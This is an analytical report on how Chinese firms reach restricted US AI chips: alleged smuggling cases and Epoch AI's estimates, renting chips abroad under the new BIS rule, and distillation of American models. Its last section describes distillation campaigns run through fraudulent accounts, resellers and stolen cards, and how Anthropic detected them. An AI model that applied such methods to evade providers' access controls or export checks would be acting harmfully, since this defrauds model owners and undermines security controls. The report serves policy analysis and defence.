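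The gap does not prove that anyone smuggled the chips. Some could have been in transit, in storage or at sites Nvidia had not counted, and Megaspeed could have sold others to permitted customers. But 50,000 processors are more than a third of what the company imported, which is a lot for ordinary delays to explain. Epoch AI's estimate of how many reached China ranges from none to all of them.

Several authorities and suppliers suspected Megaspeed long before prosecutors charged anyone. The US Commerce and Justice departments say they began investigating in 2024 (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026, *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*). In February 2025 Singapore opened an inquiry into possible false declarations connected with server purchases. US investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Megaspeed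 says that its business is lawful and that it is conducting an internal inquiry.

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a third defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, to their case against Liaw and Chang. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the conspirators diverted servers to China for Megaspeed and its customers, among others. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports that Shao runs several companies, one of which develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. Prosecutors allege that he used his companies to conceal who the servers were for.

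According to Inquisitr's account of the indictment, Supermicro's compliance staff put a hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025. Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the company's checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers for Shao, and wrote that Megaspeed was the real buyer. In July, after Nvidia had also barred Megaspeed, Liaw allegedly wrote to Shao, "Boss, can you quickly order 256 servers?"

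If these allegations are true, the compliance staff made the right decision and a senior executive at their company helped the customer get around it. A list of forbidden customers works only against buyers who use their own names or whose connections the seller can discover.

The new indictment makes it more plausible that Megaspeed's missing processors went to China, but it is not direct evidence. It concerns servers that others allegedly ordered from Supermicro, whereas the 50,000 missing processors were among those Megaspeed itself imported. Epoch AI reports that Megaspeed's suppliers were Nvidia and Aivres, another server maker. Megaspeed is not a defendant, and prosecutors have not accused its former chief executive of wrongdoing.

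### Nvidia's denials

Prosecutors now allege that $510 million worth of servers went to China in the few weeks up to mid-May 2025. That month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, and said that one of the company's new systems weighed nearly two tons and would not fit in a pocket. Size was little protection, because many of Nvidia's chips go into far smaller servers, and the alleged smugglers used ordinary freight companies and false papers.

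In early December 2026 Huang told lawmakers that Nvidia had not found evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, and promised to "get to the bottom" of the matter. Shao was indicted the following week. Huang had a conflict of interest, since he has acknowledged an affair with a Megaspeed executive. He resigned over the revelations in November, and the board reinstated him less than two weeks later. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had no evidence that Huang had broken the law.

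Nvidia may have been telling the truth about what it knew. In the Supermicro case, the alleged lies were mostly aimed at the server maker, and Nvidia was one step further from the buyer. But a lack of evidence of diversion doesn't show that the chips stayed where they should. In Megaspeed's case, Nvidia counted 50,000 fewer processors than Bloomberg had traced in import records.

### Other cases, and what courts have established

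On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer in southern California. In *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), the Justice Department announced charges and alleged that Lui and others bought servers in 2023 and 2024, named false end users and sent the machines to China through Malaysia and Singapore. EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months, according to Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026). Shipping companies are normally paid to move goods, so payments that large from them to a hardware dealer are an obvious warning sign to anyone who can see the account.

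The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes a March 2026 case in which the defendants allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian company and send them to China through Thailand. Because the alleged smuggling was only attempted, the case adds to the number of prosecutions but not to the number of chips that reached China.

The table separates what defendants have admitted from what prosecutors still have to prove.

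| Person or company | Allegation or admission | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | Admitted four counts in the Supermicro case | Guilty plea, awaiting sentence |
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China | Plea deal |
| Liaw | Diversion through Company-1 and for Megaspeed | Denies the charges, awaiting trial |
| Chang | The same conspiracy | Fugitive |
| Shao | Orders for Megaspeed and customers in China | Charged on 8 December, fugitive |
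| Lui (EarthMade) | More than $300 million of servers, 2023–24 | Arrested on 1 October |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Attempt to send chips through Thailand | Charged in March |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 processors unaccounted for | Under investigation, not charged |

### How Epoch AI counts smuggled chips

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so in April 2026 Epoch AI estimated the total through the end of 2025 with two separate models, one of chips leaving the lawful supply chain and one of sales inside China. Every smuggled chip must pass through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree. Epoch AI ran each model many times, picking a random value for every uncertain input, and reported the median result and the range containing 90% of the results.

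#### The diversion model

The first model starts with a list of alleged diversions from indictments and news investigations. These total about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s because newer chips are more powerful. Epoch AI's figures imply that one Nvidia B200 counts as about two and a half H100s.

Supermicro accounts for 141,000 of the H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for 111,000. Together they make up 89% of the list, but both investigations are unfinished, and no court has yet established how many chips either case involved. If only the $510 million of Supermicro servers reached China, and none of Megaspeed's missing chips did, the total would fall to about 59,000. That is an extreme assumption, since prosecutors allege that most of Company-1's servers went to China.

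Epoch AI discounts the list to allow for this. It assumes that $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion of the Supermicro servers were diverted, along with anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It then reduces the total to account for inaccurate reporting, using a middle value of 80% for the reports' accuracy.

The model then divides by the detection rate, the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI's middle value is about 25%, which assumes that investigators and journalists have found one smuggled chip in four. Epoch AI based this partly on research into other crimes, where the detection rate is about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It chose a higher rate than for some other kinds of smuggling because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments. A high detection rate therefore does not mean that officials stop many chips on the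 way. The EarthMade charges, for example, came about two years after the last alleged shipment.

Epoch AI's main text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80% for the detection rate, but its notes give 10% to 60%. Both give a middle value of about a quarter.

The table shows how much the rate matters. The middle column counts every alleged chip. The last column uses the middle value of each of Epoch AI's discounts. It counts three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of Megaspeed's missing chips and all the chips in the smaller cases, then takes 80% of the sum, which leaves 153,000 H100-equivalents.

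| Detection rate | Total if all 282,000 are real | Total after discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.82 million | 1.53 million |
| 25% | 1.13 million | 612,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 353,000 | 191,000 |

Epoch AI's diversion model gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate produces nearly the same range, as the last column shows, so this one assumption accounts for much of the uncertainty. Choosing 60% or 80% matters only at the low end, where it changes the total by about 64,000.

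Using a single detection rate for all smuggling is also a simplification, because small deals are easier to hide than large schemes. At 25%, the undiscovered chips in the last column come to 459,000 H100-equivalents, as many as in three more schemes the size of Supermicro's. Those chips may be spread across many small deals rather than a few large schemes. If investigators find half of the chips in large schemes like the two at the top of the list, but only 5% of those in smaller ones, the same discounted evidence implies about 738,000 H100-equivalents, most of them from small deals.

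#### The resale model

The second model multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. In the summer of 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors offering banned chips, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell them. Reporters spoke to only some of these dealers. One said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000.

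Based on this reporting, Epoch AI assumes that 38 to 150 dealers were active in 2024 and that a typical dealer sold about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. If 75 dealers sold 1,600 chips each, near the middle of both ranges, they would sell 120,000 chips in total. Some Chinese companies arrange their own smuggling rather than use a dealer whom a reporter could find. Epoch AI's middle assumption is that dealers handle 82% of the trade, which would raise the illustrative total to about 146,000 chips.

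The estimate for 2025 uses a wider range of 20 to 200 dealers because reporters had published fewer counts. It also allows for much larger dealers between April and July, when the United States had stopped sales of the H20 to China. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of chips in those months, including about $400 million through a single seller.

The resale model gives a median estimate of about 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Sellers of illegal goods have reasons to exaggerate, which weakens the estimate. Several advertisements may also offer the same chips, and a store can claim to have chips that it would have to find after taking an order.

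#### Combining the two

Epoch AI averaged random results from the two models, giving somewhat more weight to the diversion model. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Although the diversion model has more weight, the estimate is closer to the resale model's median because both models occasionally produce very high totals. For example, if one model gives 300,000 and the other 1.5 million, their equally weighted average is 900,000, well above either model's median.

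Averaging also narrows the range. The combined lower bound of 290,000 is higher than that of either model, because the two rarely give very low results at the same time. This is reasonable if their errors are independent, but the models share some evidence. Five small cases appear in both lists, and Epoch AI acknowledges that some chips in the *Financial Times* investigation may be the same ones that prosecutors later described in the Supermicro case. The uncertainty is therefore probably wider than the published range.

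The EarthMade case became public after Epoch AI made its estimate and is not in its list. If all of the alleged $300 million was spent on eight-chip servers at the price in Lui's known order, it bought about 8,500 chips, which would add about 3% to the list if they were H100s. One case cannot show whether the detection rate is 10% or 80%, but it confirms that some smuggling from 2023 and 2024 was still not public in April 2026.

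### How other estimates compare

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024. Their 90% range ran from 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the publication ChinaTalk, then used their figure as the starting point for an estimate of the total through 2025. Epoch AI compares the results with its own, in H100-equivalents:

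| Period | Earlier estimate (90% range) | Epoch AI (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| Total | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

Epoch AI's estimate of the total computing power smuggled is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's, because it counts about 23% more chips (466,000 against 378,000) and its average chip is about 19% more powerful. Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, while ChinaTalk assumed a larger share of H100s. The Supermicro indictment supports Epoch AI's assumption, because prosecutors allege that B200s were going to China from April 2025.

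The similar totals are weaker confirmation than they appear because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's resale model borrows the CNAS method and several of its ranges. If reporters in 2024 misjudged how many dealers were active or how much they sold, all three estimates would be wrong in the same direction. Epoch AI's diversion model is more independent, but its result depends on the assumed detection rate.

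C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, looked for individual purchases and shipments instead of estimating a total. It found in Chinese government records that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, from sellers who bundled the chips into larger contracts. It also found 50 shipments in trade data from 2023 to 2025 that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. These were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is close to the price of a single server in the EarthMade case.

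The shipments' total value is about half a percent of Company-1's purchases from Supermicro. C4ADS counted only chips that documents explicitly mentioned, and says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. Customs data can expose shippers who describe their goods accurately, but are much less useful against those who mislabel them. The university purchases still show restricted chips reaching identifiable buyers, many with ties to China's government and defence industry.

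### What share of China's computing power is smuggled?

Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be about a third of China's total AI computing power and about 3% of the world's. Epoch AI estimates that the roughly 300,000 in public allegations equal a quarter of what China had lawfully imported or made itself, which implies a lawful supply of about 1.2 million. With that lawful supply, smuggled chips would make up about 19% of China's total at the low end of Epoch AI's range and 57% at the high end.

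At the low end of the estimates, smuggling is a useful supplement to China's lawful supply, and most of it has already been alleged publicly. The high estimates imply that smugglers have brought in more computing power than Chinese factories and licensed American sellers have supplied combined. An amount between these extremes is more likely than either, but the evidence doesn't rule either out.

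These figures stop at the end of 2025. Since then, the United States has allowed some H200 sales, which could reduce demand for smuggled H200s, and prosecutors have broken up some of the largest alleged schemes. But licensed sellers still cannot supply the B200, and Beijing has limited how many H200s its companies may import, so some buyers have reason to keep paying smugglers. Epoch AI also counts only chips physically in China, not those that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries.

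## Can a barred company rent the chips abroad instead?

A Chinese AI company that cannot import an advanced chip may still be able to use one in Malaysia. Its engineers send data and software over the internet to a data centre there, run the calculations on its chips, and download the finished model. No chip enters China, so nobody has to repack a server or invent a buyer. Renting chips this way was generally lawful until November 2026.

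### Why renting was not exporting

The American definition of an export comes from a time when companies mostly shipped goods, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). It fits items that cross a border or change hands, but a rented chip stays in the cloud company's racks.

BIS applied the definition to cloud computing in three advisory opinions. In 2009 it concluded that a company supplying computing power does not export whatever its customer makes with that power. In 2011 it concluded that cloud companies did not need export licences for foreign IT staff who could access customers' controlled data. In 2014 it concluded that letting customers use software online, without downloading it, is not an export of the software. BIS wrote all three opinions in response to particular facts, years before it restricted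 AI chips.

The rules therefore drew an odd distinction between owning a chip and using one. From November 2023, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary needed a licence to buy 1,000 H100s for a data centre in Malaysia, but not to rent 1,000 H100s that a Malaysian company had bought for the same building.

### Who rented, and how much

In an early example, the speech-recognition company iFlytek rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties after the United States cut off direct sales, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*.

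Later deals were much larger. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cites reports that Alibaba trained its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centres. It also cites reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was using a company called Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia. That project was worth more than $2.5 billion, about 25 times the value of the hardware Aolani had before the deal.

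Chinese companies also rented chips elsewhere. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips that an Indonesian telecoms company had bought for a data centre in Jakarta. The following month the *Financial Times* reported that Tencent was using Blackwell chips in Japan through a Japanese company, Datasection.

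If one B200 counts as two and a half H100s, as Epoch AI's figures imply, the ByteDance project alone comes to about 90,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 14% of Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025. But the reports describe a deployment in progress, so some of the chips may not have been running yet.

There is no good estimate of the total, but SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since BIS changed the rules in November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, that would rent about 240,000 H100s for three years. The contracts may run for other periods, and some of the business may not have involved Chinese customers. Even so, renting was probably large enough to matter alongside smuggling.

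### Earlier attempts to close the gap

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training the most capable AI models. The proposal would not have covered an independent Malaysian company. In October 2024 BIS began letting foreign data centres apply to receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that operators first had to pass a review that could require details about their customers. An operator that wanted to keep its customers private did not have to apply.

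The proposed Remote Access Security Act would broaden BIS's power by letting it require licences when a foreign person uses a controlled item over a network and the use could seriously threaten national security. BIS would decide which items and customers to cover. The House of Representatives passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed the new version in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, and in March it was waiting in the Senate Banking Committee.

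The bill's supporters disagreed about whether BIS needed it. Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version, said that BIS had "no authority to require a license" for remote access. The House committee thought BIS could already control remote access by restricting how foreign buyers use exported chips, and that the bill would make this simpler. BIS chose to restrict how buyers use the chips. *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the US government was considering limits that could create new compliance work for data centres in Southeast Asia.

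### The November 2026 rule

Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, anyone who exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use it to supply a lot of computing power to a Chinese company. The rule does not classify renting out a chip as an export.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies this to customers based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, and to customers elsewhere whose ultimate parent company is based in one of those places. It covers indirect access, such as through a reseller. It applies to the chips under the main export control and to servers that contain them.

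The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure BIS uses to classify chips. The table converts this into numbers of chips.

| Chip | Approximate TPP of each | Chips needed to reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 2,400 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 330 |

ByteDance's reported project in Malaysia is more than 100 times the threshold, and INF Tech's in Jakarta is about seven times.

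A customer who stays below the threshold can still train smaller models and do research on rented chips, but would find it hard to train a leading model. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. The same training would take about five months on 750 H100s, which is just under the limit. On ByteDance's 36,000 B200s, it would take little more than a day if the work could be divided perfectly. Leading models now need far more computing than V3 did, and the V3 figure leaves out the experiments before the final run.

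A cloud company cannot stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's work across its own connected sites. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and balance work as a unit. A customer might instead rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated companies. Training one model across them would be slow, because long-distance links carry much less data than cables inside a building, and connecting the sites might also make them count as linked. But the customer could serve a finished model to users without connecting the sites, since each copy needs only a few servers.

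#### Who has to check

The rule requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from a company's deliberate failure to ask. A server maker that ships 5,000 chips to a new Malaysian company with one Chinese client cannot protect itself by leaving the client's name off the form.

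The duty continues after delivery. If a Malaysian company buys 2,000 H100s to serve local banks and a year later rents half of them to a Chinese lab, it then needs a licence because it has changed what the chips are used for, even though no chip has moved.

Data centres that were already supplying more than the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to a cloud company that wants Nvidia's next chips, but a weaker one to a company that exists to serve a single Chinese client and already has the hardware it needs.

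BIS will review applications case by case, so a Chinese company might get permission to rent B200s in Malaysia even though BIS would almost certainly refuse to let it buy them.

#### What the rule leaves out

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products an app shows its users, are exempt because BIS reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. This spares shopping and social media companies, but the exemption depends on how the chips are used. ByteDance, which both recommends videos and trains language models, could switch the same B200s from one task to the other.

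According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), companies with American headquarters must file monthly reports to keep their exemption from the licence requirements for Malaysia and the four other newly restricted countries. The exemption does not cover remote access, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs permission to rent more than the threshold to a Chinese customer.

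Data centres inside the United States appear to be a larger gap. The rule covers chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers abroad, so it does not cover a chip that stays in Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act would cover such a chip. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the new rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it.

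The rule's treatment of the past is also in dispute. Morrison Foerster describes BIS's current position on the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely as "contestable". BIS may view some old contracts less favourably than operators who relied on the 2009 opinion had assumed.

### What a cloud company can see

A cloud company knows more about its customer than a server maker does. It bills the customer every month, records every login and can cut off access within minutes, while a server maker may never hear from a buyer again after delivery.

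In an identity check, often called "know your customer", the cloud company starts with the customer's registration papers, address and owners. It then traces ownership up to the ultimate parent, compares the names with the Entity List and looks at who is paying. Wise (2026), a trade lawyer, told cloud companies to expect to verify customers and document individual transactions if Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act. Latham & Watkins suggests also checking where users connect from and logging what they do.

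These checks work well on a customer that rents under its own name, such as ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, whose parent anyone can look up, but less well on a reseller. Suppose a small Singapore software company, owned by two local people, rents 2,000 H100s in Malaysia for six months and gives the passwords to a lab in Beijing. The cloud company sees a Singapore customer, a Singapore bank account and, if the lab connects through a server in Singapore, Singapore internet addresses.

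The size of the bill is harder to disguise. At $2 an hour, those chips would cost about $17.5 million, and a software company with ten employees would have trouble explaining where it got the money or why it needed them. A careful provider would ask for the company's accounts and the names of its customers. The reseller could lie, but it would need false contracts and a believable business, much as smugglers' shell companies do.

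The provider also has to want to find problems with its clients. Aolani's hardware was set to grow about 25-fold through its deal with ByteDance, and a company in that position has little reason to scrutinize its main client. The Gujarat auditors who found so few polluting factories had the same conflict of interest, because the factories paid them.

#### Recognising a training run

The provider can learn something from how a customer uses the chips, even if it never reads the customer's data.

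| What the provider can measure | Training a large model | Answering users' requests |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | One large block, reserved for weeks or months | Many small groups, with the number changing as demand changes |
| Electricity | High day and night, apart from faults and pauses | Rises and falls with the time of day |
| Traffic between servers | Very heavy, because the chips constantly combine their results | Mostly within small groups of servers |
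| Traffic to the internet | Light once the data has arrived | A constant stream of requests and replies |

A training run on 10,000 chips is therefore hard to mistake for website hosting. The signs are less clear in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results. Much of that work is generating answers, so it resembles serving users and can run on scattered groups of chips.

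A provider can also learn little from usage about who is training the model or what it is for. A Japanese drug company and a Chinese military contractor could produce the same electricity readings. Training a recommender system can also occupy a large block of chips for days, which makes the exemption hard to police from power and traffic alone. Providers can best use this evidence to check what a customer has already told them. If a customer claims to be running a shopping app, but its 5,000 chips run at full load all night with almost no outside traffic, the provider has good reason to ask questions.

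### Objections to restricting access

Industry's most immediate objection is lost business. If the $12.58 billion figure is roughly right, the rule disrupted a lot of investment within weeks. Before the rule, the American Action Forum, a US think tank, warned that bills restricting remote access would probably also limit AI development in the United States. Cloud companies that lose large customers have less money to spend on new chips, and those customers may turn to Chinese suppliers.

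Supporters can reply that advanced chips have been scarce, so a data centre that loses a Chinese tenant should be able to find another. The House committee made a similar argument against selling H200s to China, pointing to shortages of memory and packaging. It also cited an official US estimate that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, which would limit how many customers could switch to Huawei. The scarcity argument is convincing for a large cloud company with a waiting list, but less so for an operator that borrowed to build for one Chinese client and must pay interest while it looks for a new tenant.

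Checking customers also costs money. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies avoiding the controls, and predicts that restricting it under the Remote Access Security Act would require more identity checks. Large cloud companies already screen customers for sanctions, while a new operator in Thailand may have to build a compliance department. The threshold limits the burden because renting 760 H100s costs about $13 million a year at $2 an hour, and few customers spend that much. But a provider has to notice when one customer splits its order among several accounts, as an importer might to stay under CBAM's 50-tonne limit.

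Privacy is a harder problem than cost. Banks and drug companies rent computers on the understanding that the owner will not look at their work, and some use encryption to prevent it. This hardly matters for the basic licence test, because the provider needs only the customer's identity and the number of chips, which it already needs for billing. The exemption for recommender systems is meant to help business, but to be sure that a customer qualifies, a provider would have to know what the customer's software does, which gives it a reason to inspect that software more closely.

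Another argument is that renting is the safest way to let Chinese companies use American chips. The chips stay outside China, and the provider can switch them off if relations worsen, which nobody can do with chips smuggled into China. Banning rentals might also push more buyers towards smugglers. But the customer keeps any model it has trained after the rental ends, so switching off the chips would only prevent further training. Case-by-case licensing could preserve some of renting's advantages if BIS approves the less risky customers and sets conditions that help it learn what they are doing.

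### The expected effect on Chinese labs

The House committee found that Chinese companies trained their most advanced models on American chips abroad and used Chinese chips largely for less demanding work, such as running finished models. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects the rule to encourage the reverse, with companies training models in China and running them overseas. That fits how the threshold works, because a company can run a model on many small, separate groups of rented chips but needs a large connected block to train one.

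Labs without enough good chips at home would train models more slowly if they could no longer rent chips abroad. Suppose a lab releases a major model every six months, and losing its rented chips would double that interval to a year. Over two years, it would release two major models instead of four.

Such a lab can still rent below the threshold, apply for licences through its cloud providers or use chips in China, so its delay might be shorter. But it could lose more access than the rule requires if providers drop Chinese customers to avoid the paperwork. Existing large rentals do not need a licence until February 2027, so any slowdown will probably not show in release dates before mid-2027.

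## Does copying a model's outputs get around the chip controls?

A Chinese lab that can't buy or rent enough advanced chips can still buy answers from an American model trained on such chips. In a process called distillation, the lab sends the stronger model (the "teacher") many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model (the "student") to produce similar ones. The lab never receives the teacher's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model.

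The chip controls do not forbid copying a model's outputs. A lab that opens accounts under false names to do so may be defrauding the model's owner, but it is avoiding the chip controls rather than evading them.

### Why answers save computing power

Developers teach models to solve hard problems largely through reinforcement learning, and most of a model's attempts may fail. A model that solves a certain kind of problem once in 200 attempts must generate about 200 solutions to get one worth learning from. A stronger model might supply a correct solution, with the reasoning written out, on its first or second attempt. A lab that trains on the stronger model's solutions saves the computing power that the failures would have used, and it can skip many of the experiments that the stronger model's developers needed to find a good training method.

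Several research teams measured the gain in 2025 using the previous year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which has 30 hard problems for school pupils. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected a Google Gemini model's worked answers to 1,000 questions and trained a freely available Alibaba model on them. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The Alibaba model's score rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when the researchers also made it reason for longer before answering.

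DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning in its January 2025 paper on its R1 model. A copy of a mid-sized Alibaba model trained by reinforcement learning scored 47%, while another copy trained on about 800,000 examples collected with the help of R1 scored 73%. R1 itself scored 80%.

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) also gives the computing time for two ways of improving a small model. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 55% to 68% and took 17,920 chip-hours. Distillation from a larger Alibaba model raised it to 74% and took 1,800 chip-hours, not counting the time spent training the larger model. But Alibaba's method rates every word the small model writes using the larger model's internal probabilities. Customers of Claude or GPT normally get only text, so an outsider should expect to save less computing time.

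Mathematics suits distillation because a lab can check the answers and discard the wrong ones. Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues had less success when they trained open models on ChatGPT's answers to general questions (*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, 2023). Human raters initially rated the models' answers about as good as ChatGPT's, but the models had mostly picked up its confident style and were hardly any better at getting facts right than before. Distillation seems to work best when the student model's earlier training has already brought it close to the ability being taught.

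### What the answers do not supply

The lab still needs a base model, which learns language and general knowledge from trillions of words of text. The s1 team needed only about 7 chip-hours because Alibaba had already done this work. DeepSeek's V3, the base for R1, took about 2.8 million chip-hours, and turning it into R1 took roughly another 147,000, or 5% of the total. The effect of distillation on the whole training bill is therefore:

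**Share of computing saved = share spent on the stage that copying replaces × fraction of that stage saved**

If distillation had cut the computing needed for the R1 stage by 90%, DeepSeek would have saved about 4.5% of its total computing. For a lab that spends half its computing on reinforcement learning, the same cut would save 45%. Developers have put much more computing into reinforcement learning since early 2025, so distillation probably weakens the chip controls more now than it did then. The formula leaves out failed experiments, which is where copying may save the most.

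A lab also needs chips to run the finished model for its users. Suppose users send a billion requests a day, each answer is 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and an H100 produces 1,000 tokens a second. The lab then needs about 11,600 H100s running constantly, no matter how it trained the model.

A student model trained only on a teacher's answers usually ends up somewhat weaker than the teacher, as in DeepSeek's experiment. A lab can improve on this by combining several teachers or by continuing with reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning again needs a lot of computing. A lab also cannot copy a model it cannot access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, includes only one case involving the company's most capable class of models, a case of distillation.

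### What the American companies reported

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gave the first detailed public count of such copying. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its reply) with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the labs allegedly went through resellers that ran large networks of accounts.

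In September, Anthropic attributed another 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. That is about nine times the February total for all three labs. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, an average of roughly one per account every 100 seconds. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) adds that Anthropic accused seven labs in all, including the phone maker Xiaomi, and that some of the operations used stolen credit cards.

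OpenAI and Google have published less. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, OpenAI traced most of the hostile distillation on its platform to China and some to Russia, and said DeepSeek had disguised where its requests came from. Google reported a sharp rise in attempts against Gemini, including one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, but said the attempts did not come only from China.

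Three US security agencies then made the accusation official in a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They named six companies and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity.

| Company accused | Reported volume | What it allegedly wanted | Accuser |
|---|---|---|---|
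| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Reasoning, and grades for use in reinforcement learning | Anthropic |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Coding, tool use, computer vision | Anthropic |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | Coding, tool use | Anthropic |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million exchanges | Step-by-step reasoning | Anthropic, reported by ClawBeat |
| StepFun | No figure | Coding, multi-step tasks | NSA, CISA and FBI |
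| Z.AI (Zhipu) | Billions of tokens | Data from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | NSA, CISA and FBI |

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a lab gained. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were far fewer than Alibaba's 151 million, but 150 times as many as the s1 team used. A lab could learn more from a few thousand well-chosen reasoning problems than from millions of routine coding requests.

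### How reliable are the accusations?

Anthropic says it identified the labs with high confidence. It compared internet addresses and other technical details of the requests, and other companies confirmed some of the findings. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched details of the Moonshot requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before the lab released the model it was training, and later checked the timing against the lab's published plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

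This evidence is fairly specific, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic holds the logs. Anthropic also competes with these labs and supports the chip controls, so it benefits if people believe Chinese progress depends on copying. OpenAI's and Google's reports make the general pattern more credible but do not confirm Anthropic's figures.

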